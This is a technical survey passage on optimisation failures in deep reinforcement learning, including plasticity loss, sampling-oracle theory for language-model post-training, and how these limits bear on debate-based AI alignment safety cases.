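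A network's ability to fit its training data can also decline after many changes of task. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) took 1,000 images of handwritten digits and labelled them with the outputs of a randomly initialised network. They trained a second network on these labels for a fixed number of steps, drew new labels, and repeated this 30 times without resetting the weights. Small networks fitted each new set of labels worse than the last, while networks with about a million parameters, or 1,000 per image, improved over successive sets.

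Lyle and colleagues saved the networks of three Atari agents at various points in training and gave each network 50,000 steps to fit random labels on states from its own replay buffer. In most games, networks from later in training fit the labels modestly worse.

The most dramatic results come from much longer training, during which a network can lose its ability to learn new tasks. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a sequence of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of ImageNet picture. On early tasks it classified up to 88% of test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task it did about as well as a linear classifier, or worse, although the tasks had not become harder.

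Dohare and colleagues also trained PPO to make a simulated ant walk. Performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although the environment had not changed. After 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode, and most of the network's units had become dormant, or almost never active. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar decline in value-based agents that cycled through several Atari games.

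### Damage that a fresh start doesn't repair

Drawing new weights for every oracle call, as the kernel theorems require, would avoid the problems caused by old weights. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) found in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* that bootstrapping causes separate problems.

"Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning" counts how many independent directions account for 99% of the variation, as measured by singular values, in the features of a value network's last hidden layer. On Atari, with a fixed dataset, only 20 to 100 of 512 directions were still in use by the end of training. A network that uses so few directions treats many different states as nearly the same, and performance generally fell along with the count. Training on four times as much data, with broader coverage,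 did not prevent this decline.

Kumar and colleagues then removed possible causes one at a time. In a small grid world, the collapse still happened when they drew new weights at the start of every round of fitted Q-iteration. It also happened when they kept the policy fixed and only evaluated it. It disappeared when they replaced the bootstrapped labels with total rewards from actual episodes.

A simplified model suggests why. If training stops early, each fit captures some directions of the value function well and others poorly. Suppose each round retains a fraction s of the labels' component in a given direction. Over many rounds, the weight of that direction approaches 1 + s + s² + …, which is 20 for s = 0.95 but only 1.1 for s = 0.1. Both directions had a weight of 1 after the first round, so the direction that is captured well gradually comes to dominate.

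Fu and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. They made the labels change more slowly by mixing in old estimates, and in most cases this only delayed learning. It slightly improved the final results only for the two smallest networks. Changes in the data distribution were also only weakly related to performance. But these experiments used small environments in which the learner could see every state and compute its labels exactly. Their larger networks, like the large networks in the digit experiment, probably had more capacity than they needed.

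### Why a policy is poor

A learner can end up with a poor policy because training did not minimise the loss, because the function class contained no good function, or because the data did not cover the states that matter. All three can produce the same final score, so an experiment to identify the cause has to vary one while holding the other two fixed.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, came close to separating poor optimisation from the limits of the function class and the data. They trained SAC on a simulated four-legged robot with nine gradient updates per environment step, but it performed badly. They then gave its replay buffer to an identical learner with fresh weights, which improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. The architecture was the same, so the function class was adequate. The data must have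 been nearly adequate too, although the new learner also collected some of its own. This leaves the old network's training as the likely explanation for its poor performance.

The old network did not necessarily have a high training loss. In another experiment, Nikishin and colleagues collected 100 transitions, updated the agent 100,000 times on them and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions. They interpret both failures as overfitting to early data, so the optimiser may have minimised the loss on that data too well.

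Fu and colleagues isolated the second cause. In eight environments small enough to compute the optimal values Q* directly, they gave fitted Q-iteration exact labels in every state, which rules out poor coverage and sampling noise. They compared its solution with the best approximation to Q* in the class. Small networks produced solutions much worse than this best approximation, likely because the class has to contain a good fit to the labels at every iteration as well as to Q*, which is the completeness condition again. Larger networks came much closer, and remained the better choice even when limited data made them overfit.

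Poor coverage is hard to separate from poor fitting, because a learner that fits badly also explores badly. Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, is a standard test of exploration. Lyle and colleagues improved scores on it without a special exploration method, by adding a penalty that keeps some functions of the network's features close to their initial values. At least part of the apparent coverage failure was therefore due to the features.

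In *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Berseth (2025) proposes a test that compares the learned policy's average return with the return of the best episode seen during training, so it needs no knowledge of the optimal policy. Poor performance is an exploration problem if the learner has never had a good episode, but not if it has had good episodes and cannot repeat them. Across several environments and algorithms, the best experience was two to three times as good as the learned policy, and Berseth concludes that optimisation is often the larger obstacle.

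Comparing a policy's average return with its best episode is fair in a deterministic environment with a fixed start, because replaying the best sequence of actions would earn the same return again. With random outcomes, the best episode may just be lucky. A policy that earns 0 or 1 with equal probability averages 0.5, so its best episode is twice as good as its average even if no better policy exists. The comparison also can't distinguish poor training from a policy class that contains no policy able to reproduce the good episodes.

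| Experiment | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh network on a failed agent's data | a class that is too small, and mostly poor coverage | whether the old network fitted badly or generalised badly |
| Exact labels in every state | poor coverage and sampling noise | whether large environments behave the same way |
| Best past episode against learned policy | poor exploration, in deterministic environments | whether training or the class is at fault |
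| Saved networks on random labels | changes in the difficulty of the labels | whether the lost ability is what limits the score |

*Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) generates control problems backwards from their solutions, so any policy's shortfall from the optimal value is known exactly. It compares two PPO learners that differ only in their optimiser, Adam or RAdam, on 80 problems each. The variance of the shortfall was about 2.6 times as large with one optimiser as with the other. With exact oracles the choice of optimiser should make no difference, so the result is evidence against treating training as an oracle call. But the optimiser also affects which data the policy collects, so the experiment does not identify the cause of the shortfall, even though the optimal value is known.

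### Resets, normalisation and classification

The simplest remedy brings training closer to what the theory assumes. Nikishin and colleagues periodically gave some or all of the network new random weights but kept the replay buffer, so the learner had to fit its accumulated data again. On the DeepMind Control tasks, this raised the average score over the middle half of runs from 501 to 656 for SAC and from 569 to 762 for DrQ, which learns from images. On 26 Atari games with little training data, SPR's score rose from 0.38 to 0.48, where 1 is human level. Emptying the buffer as well was very harmful, as expected if a reset works as a fresh oracle call on all the old data.

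There are milder methods than a full reset. Shrink and Perturb, which Ash and Adams proposed for warm starts, multiplies the weights by a factor below 1 and adds a small amount of new random weights. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) reports that this method did better than retraining from scratch in that paper's setting. Dohare and colleagues' continual backpropagation reinitialises a tiny fraction of the least-used units at each step. It kept the network learning on the ImageNet tasks and, when combined with a slight penalty on large weights, largely prevented the collapse in performance on the ant task.

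Normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, has had less consistent results. *Plasticine* (2025), a benchmark of remedies for loss of plasticity, describes layer normalisation as highly effective, whereas Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation made it worse. The effect probably depends on the task and the kind of normalisation. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fixes the length of both weights and features. It also rescales rewards and changes the loss function, so its results are weak evidence about normalisation alone.

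Changing the loss has produced some of the largest gains. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) divide the range of possible values into bins and train the network to predict a probability for each bin. The predicted value is the average of the bin values, weighted by these probabilities. With bins at 0, 1, 2 and so on, a label of 2.3 can become a probability of 0.7 on 2 and 0.3 on 3. Their preferred version, HL-Gauss, spreads each label over about six neighbouring bins, following a normal curve. Compared with squared error, it improved results by about 30% on single Atari games with one type of large network and by 67% on simulated robot manipulation. In agents trained on many Atari tasks at once, either different games or variants of one game, it multiplied performance by 1.8 to 2.1.

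With an exact oracle, plenty of data and a rich enough class, switching from squared error to classification would make little difference, because both losses have almost the same best prediction, the average label. The gain must therefore come from how real networks train and generalise. In Farebrother and colleagues' experiments, keeping the bins but training on squared error gave no improvement. On Atari, the advantage disappeared when they switched off the random repetition of actions that normally makes the games unpredictable. Most of it also disappeared when the learner evaluated the fixed policy that had collected the data instead of improving its own. Classification therefore seems to help with noisy labels and with labels that shift as the policy improves.

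Recent studies show that remedies for plasticity loss do not always help. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested remedies in learners that train only on fresh data from the current policy. Several remedies developed for other settings failed, and some were worse than doing nothing, but a group of "regenerative" methods worked consistently. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC on three control tasks with controlled amounts of noise. Remedies helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as observations became noisier, but resets combined with layer normalisation did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise. In the hardest settings, the main problem was unstable bootstrapping rather than a gradual loss of plasticity.

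Plasticity can also decline without a visible drop in performance. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies on a fixed dataset, then lets them interact with the environment. Longer training on the dataset left their score at the start of online training about the same but reduced the share of active units, and policies that had trained for 1 or 2 million steps then improved little online. The link between fewer active units and poor online improvement is a correlation, since longer training also changes a network in other ways.

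There is still no agreed explanation for plasticity loss. *AltNet* (2025) calls its precise cause unknown. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) offers a theory with two mechanisms and a remedy for one of them, the weakening of gradients during training. Six months later, *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) still described the causal mechanisms as not clearly identified. It also found that the amount of randomness in PPO's actions significantly affects how much plasticity the network loses. Theorists would treat this randomness as part of exploration, but it also changes how well the optimiser works.

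Keeping a network easy to train may also limit the functions it can represent. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep networks without non-linear units don't lose plasticity, but such networks can represent only linear functions.

### Are approximate oracles good enough?

An oracle may not need to be perfect to be useful. Most of the guarantees include a term for the error of each call, HOMER solved its combination locks with ordinary training, and DQN learned to play Atari games even though its regressions were only partly solved.

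An oracle that minimises the training loss exactly can be worse for learning than one that minimises it poorly. Fu and colleagues found that too many gradient steps per sample made fitted Q-iteration worse, because the network overfitted. Performance rose modestly when they stopped each fit at the point of lowest true error, which only an experimenter with access to the right answer can do.

But the theorems require the error to be small in every call, on the states that matter, and the permitted errors can be tiny, such as the one part in a million in VALOR's example. No experiment described here comes close to showing that networks achieve this. The theorems also usually assume that one bound on the error holds for every call, but loss of plasticity can make later calls less accurate than earlier ones. If the error rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.02 over 20 calls, then even if the errors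 only add up, they total 0.21, compared with 0.02 if the error had stayed at 0.001. An accuracy check early in training would miss most of that increase.

The reply is more convincing for some algorithms than for others. PSDP, and HOMER, which uses it, learn from rewards that the agent collected, and Kumar and colleagues saw no collapse with labels of that kind. FALCON needs only 20 calls for a million rounds, so it can use a newly initialised network for each one. GOLF bootstraps, and fresh weights did not fix the collapse in bootstrapped learners. CPI avoids bootstrapping, but it needs 240,000 iterations in the earlier example, and training a new network for each is hardly realistic. Implementers will be tempted to continue from the old weights instead, and networks trained that way lost their ability to learn in Dohare and colleagues' experiments.

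## Language models as sampling oracles

The learners in the previous sections start with an untrained policy and need an oracle to search a huge class for a good one. Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a base model that has already learned to predict text. Such a model sometimes writes correct proofs and working programs, and its users can draw as many responses as available compute allows. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, therefore replace the optimisation oracle with a sampling oracle. The learner may request random responses from the model, and the analysis counts the requests. The framework does not assume that any oracle can find the best policy in a class.

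The setting is a contextual bandit, in which each problem lasts one step. A prompt x is the context, a complete response y is the action, and a human rater or a proof checker returns a reward between 0 and R_max. The number of actions is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. Foster and colleagues count reward queries and samples separately because a human judgement usually costs much more than another draw from the model.

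### Tilting the base model

The learner wants a high reward without moving too far from the base model π_ref, so it maximises

J_β(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π, π_ref),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new response probabilities differ from the old ones. The policy class consists of linear softmax policies,

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(θ·φ(x, y)/β),

where φ(x, y) is a vector of d features and θ a vector of weights. If the reward is linear in the features, the best policy for J_β has exactly this form.

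Suppose the base model gives the right answer 1% of the time, and that right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0. For β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the weight of the right answer by e^10 and gives that answer 99.6% of the time. For β = 0.5, it multiplies the weight by only e^2 and gives the right answer 7% of the time.

A weak sampling oracle draws responses from the base model for any prompt, while a strong one draws from π_θ for any θ the learner proposes. Both return the features of each response they draw, and the learner has access to no other features.

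### What a probability of one in a million costs

The coverage coefficient C_cov is the largest value of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and responses, where π* is the best policy for J_β. This coefficient compares response probabilities, whereas earlier sections used "coverage" to describe the states that policies reach.

Suppose a prompt has one correct answer, which the base model gives with probability 10⁻⁶. Sampling that answer takes a million draws on average. The chance of seeing it at least once is 63% after a million draws and 95% after three million. For β = 0.03, the best policy gives the correct answer almost every time, so C_cov is about a million. For β = 0.1, the penalty for deviating from the base model is so strong that even the best policy gives the correct answer only 2% of the time, and C_cov is about 21,600. For any β, C_cov is at most e^(R_max/β).

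This is simple arithmetic about one way of searching, and a cleverer learner might do better. With a strong oracle and the right θ, a single draw would almost certainly return the answer. The features of wrong answers might also hint at where the right one is. Foster and colleagues prove that neither possibility helps in the worst case. With R_max = 1, any algorithm that learns a good policy must either query the reward of at least an eighth of all possible responses or make at least about

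min{e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C_cov}

calls to the sampling oracle, even a strong one.

The hard case contains one hidden response with a high reward. Tilting the model towards a direction θ makes this response likely only if θ nearly matches the true direction θ*. The learner can either guess directions, which takes a number of attempts exponential in d, or keep sampling from the base model until the response appears.

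For β = 0.03 and 37,000 features, the first two terms are both about 17 million, so the coverage coefficient of a million determines the bound. With 1,000 features, the first term is 1.6 and the bound is trivial. The theorem therefore shows that every general method needs a million draws on some problems with many features, but not that every answer with probability 10⁻⁶ takes that many to find.

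The number of reward queries need not depend on coverage. XPO, a method from 2024 that adds an exploration bonus to its training objective, needs about d²/ε² of them however poor the base model is. But its objective is not convex, and nobody knew how to optimise it in polynomial time. Online DPO, a more common method that samples pairs of responses from the current model and fits the model to their rewards, is easy to run but explores only by chance, so the number of reward queries it needs can grow in proportion to C_cov.

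### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few reward queries and runs in time polynomial in C_cov. It uses only the weak oracle and has two phases. The first builds a "spanner", a small set of comparisons that covers the directions in feature space that matter:

1. For each new prompt, draw pairs of responses from the base model and compute the difference between their features.
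2. Skip a pair if the stored comparisons already cover its direction well.
3. Otherwise query both rewards, store the comparison and go on to the next prompt.

The second phase repeats three steps:

1. Fit θ by least squares to all the reward differences so far.
2. Predict reward differences with this θ, but set the prediction to zero in any direction that the spanner doesn't cover.
3. For a new prompt, draw one response from the base model and one from the base model tilted by these predictions. Query both rewards and add them to the data.

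Finally, the algorithm returns one of the tilted policies from the second phase at random.

The test in the first phase keeps the number of reward queries small. With typical settings and a tolerance of 0.2, the learner stores 24 comparisons with a feature difference of length 1 in a given direction and skips any further ones, so it can draw millions of pairs in search of a rare direction without querying millions of rewards.

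Setting uncertain predictions to zero keeps the tilted policy easy to sample. For β = 0.03, overestimating a reward by 0.2 would multiply a response's probability by almost 800. Without such errors, few responses are more than about C_cov times as likely under the tilted policy as under the base model. The learner can therefore use rejection sampling, which draws responses from the base model and accepts each with a probability that grows with its predicted reward. This takes on the order of C_cov draws.

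The algorithm needs about

R_max²d²/(β·min{ε, β})

reward queries, and the number of samples is C_cov·R_max²/β² times the square of that. With ten features, R_max = 1, β = 0.03, ε = 0.1 and a coverage coefficient of a million, this comes to 111,000 reward queries and about 10^19 samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm matches the lower bound in its dependence on coverage, but the other factors are far too large for practical use. The finished policy is also expensive, because it still needs about C_cov draws from the base model for each response. In the example, every answer would cost about a million draws even after training.

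This may be partly unavoidable. Foster and colleagues call an algorithm proper if it explores only with policies π_θ from the class. Every method that trains the model on a modified loss and then samples from it, such as XPO, is proper. Under the Randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, no proper algorithm can both use polynomially many reward queries and run in time polynomial in d and e^(1/β), even with a strong oracle. In the proof, responses stand for clauses of a logical formula. Each π_θ almost always returns a useless blank response unless θ encodes an assignment that satisfies many of the clauses, and finding such an assignment is hard. SpannerSampling avoids this problem by filtering the base model's responses, which produces policies outside the class. Learning 3-term DNF formulas is likewise intractable for proper methods but tractable for improper ones.

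The framework still needs some optimisation, since SpannerSampling fits θ by least squares, which is easy for linear features. Foster and colleagues describe the extension to general non-linear policies as perhaps the most important question they leave open.

### Exploring token by token

If a correct answer requires 20 choices and the base model gets each one right half the time, the whole answer has probability 2⁻²⁰, so sampling it takes about a million draws on average. But each choice is easy to get right on its own, so a learner that could work on one at a time might need far fewer draws.

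The token-level coverage coefficient C_cond is the largest ratio between the best policy's probability of a next token and the base model's, over all positions and partial responses. In the example it is about 2, while C_cov is about a million. A second algorithm, MTSS (MultiTurnSpannerSampling), works backwards from the last token and keeps a set of informative partial responses from which it can restart. Its running time is polynomial in C_cond.

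MTSS assumes that the best policy is a linear softmax at every token. This doesn't follow from linear rewards, because a token's value depends on an average over all possible continuations. Some assumption of this kind is necessary. In the tree with a single rewarded leaf, for instance, restarting halfway down reveals nothing. Foster and colleagues regard the result as a proof of concept, and its polynomial is much worse than SpannerSampling's.

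| Algorithm | Reward queries | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | can grow as min{C_cov, e^(R_max/β)} | two samples per round |
| XPO | d²/ε² | not polynomial under the Randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis |
| SpannerSampling | R_max²d²/(β·min{ε, β}) | polynomial in C_cov |
| MTSS | polynomial in d, the response length and 1/ε | polynomial in C_cond |

*The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) isolates the value of restarting from a partial response. The model in its example is built around a hidden sequence of 50 binary tokens. As long as a response has followed this sequence, the model picks the correct next token with probability 0.6. After one wrong token, it chooses at random. A learner that always starts from the beginning needs at least 25 billion responses to determine the last token reliably, even if it sees the model's full probabilities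 at every step. A learner that can return to a partial response finds the whole sequence with 95% probability from about 17,300 single-token samples, by taking the most common next token at each position.

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) considers a learner that can restart from any partial response, sample the next token, and use a model to estimate how promising the partial response is. If those estimates are not accurate enough, then even with restarts, the time needed grows exponentially with the response length in the worst case.

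Coverage comes from pretraining. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) shows that next-token prediction can improve coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy, the loss it directly minimises. Reinforcement learning may therefore improve one base model more than another with a similar loss.

### Does training find what the base model rarely samples?

The standard measure for this question is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. A model with a pass@1 of 1% on a problem has a pass@256 of 92% on it.

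*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell. Training on a stronger model's responses raised pass@k across the whole range of k, so the small models could learn new solutions when given them.

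This suggests that training mostly increased the frequency of answers the base model could already produce. Training also used few samples per prompt. With eight attempts, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time has only about an 8% chance of yielding at least one correct answer. Yue and colleagues tried 32 attempts, which helped slightly, but they left open whether much larger training runs would surpass the base model.

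There is also a clear example of discovery in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for a puzzle game about sorting robots, so no model could have seen solutions in it. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each. Training with a pass/fail reward made no progress. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, for about 100 steps, before switching to pass/fail. The success rate stayed below 1% for another 450 steps, then rose suddenly, and the final model solved every test problem.

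A pass@128 of zero on 100 test problems means no success in 12,800 attempts, which is compatible with an average success rate of up to about one in 4,000. More importantly, training gave partial credit, so the model only had to produce programs that passed a few more tests than the others, and those were not rare. The result shows that training can reach solutions far outside the base model's usual range, but it doesn't contradict the lower bound, whose hidden response offers no partial credit. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that similar plateaus and jumps occur when training mixes tasks of very different difficulty, with the easier tasks as stepping stones.

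Other experiments directly vary the base model's initial probability of producing the target behaviour. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model that initially produced the behaviour about 3.5% of the time learned it after a plateau of 40 steps, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. The two models differ in other ways too, but further training that raised or lowered this probability in the same model also had a strong effect.

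*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise account of when learning succeeds. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games in which a key usually opens a chest. After the key has failed twice, it is better to try another tool, and the researchers controlled how often the games showed this. They then used GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that beat the group's average. If every attempt in a group fails, the model learns nothing from that group.

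Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools for none of the nine kinds of obstacle and 53 learned it for all nine. The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win, computed from the base model before training, predicted the outcome. Runs had a 10% chance of learning with about 10 such groups, 50% with 35 and 90% with 80. When switching started at 1 in 232 relevant decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made it rarer. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs that started at 1 in 232 learned to switch.

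If the threshold of 35 applied to the earlier example, the model would need about 35 million attempts, in groups of 16, for an even chance of learning an answer with probability 10⁻⁶, compared with a million to see it once. This is only a rough guide, because the threshold varied with the training recipe and the model's size. In these games, success on some obstacles also taught the model to switch tools on others. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The coverage coefficient depends on the worst prompt, so it doesn't capture this transfer.

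Deliberate exploration can make better use of a limited number of attempts. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) uses the model's internal representations to look for novel and diverse responses, much as SpannerSampling's first phase uses features. The method found correct answers more efficiently than random sampling for most combinations of model and task.

### Safety arguments that assume successful optimisation

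Some arguments that an AI system is safe depend on training having come close to the highest possible reward. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI research assistant. In training, two AI debaters argue about an answer, and a judge's verdict determines their rewards. Its first claim is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy. Its second is that the debaters are mostly honest in any such equilibrium. The first claim assumes a good optimiser for a two-player game. Buhl and colleagues offer only weak evidence for this, because the polynomial-time methods they cite apply to games small enough to write out as a table, and debate is too large for that. They have no good evidence that gradient descent avoids poor local optima, and they call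 the lack of guarantees about exploration a major gap.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, wrote in a 2018 forum discussion that all the evidence so far was consistent with gradient descent on neural networks effectively obtaining an online regret bound. Such a bound would keep the total loss close to that of a good learnable model even as the tasks change, provided training continues. Buhl and colleagues rely on a similar idea for deployment. If one decision can do at most ρ of damage and the developer retrains after every k decisions, then with a perfect training objective the total shortfall over T decisions is of order ρk√T. For ρ = 1, k = 100 and a million decisions, that is about 100,000, or a tenth of the worst case. But the later experiments on loss of plasticity count against Christiano's claim as a general rule, and a bound on prediction errors wouldn't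 ensure that the learner tries the actions it needs to learn about.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of the safety case's authors work, argues in *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* that harm remains possible even if every reward-optimal policy is safe, because training may not explore enough to reach one. In the 90 runs of the chest game where switching was rarest, for example, training moved the models further from the optimal policy, so a proof that the optimal policy is safe would not have shown that those models were safe. AISI's *Learning Theory* adds that a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely in a different setting.
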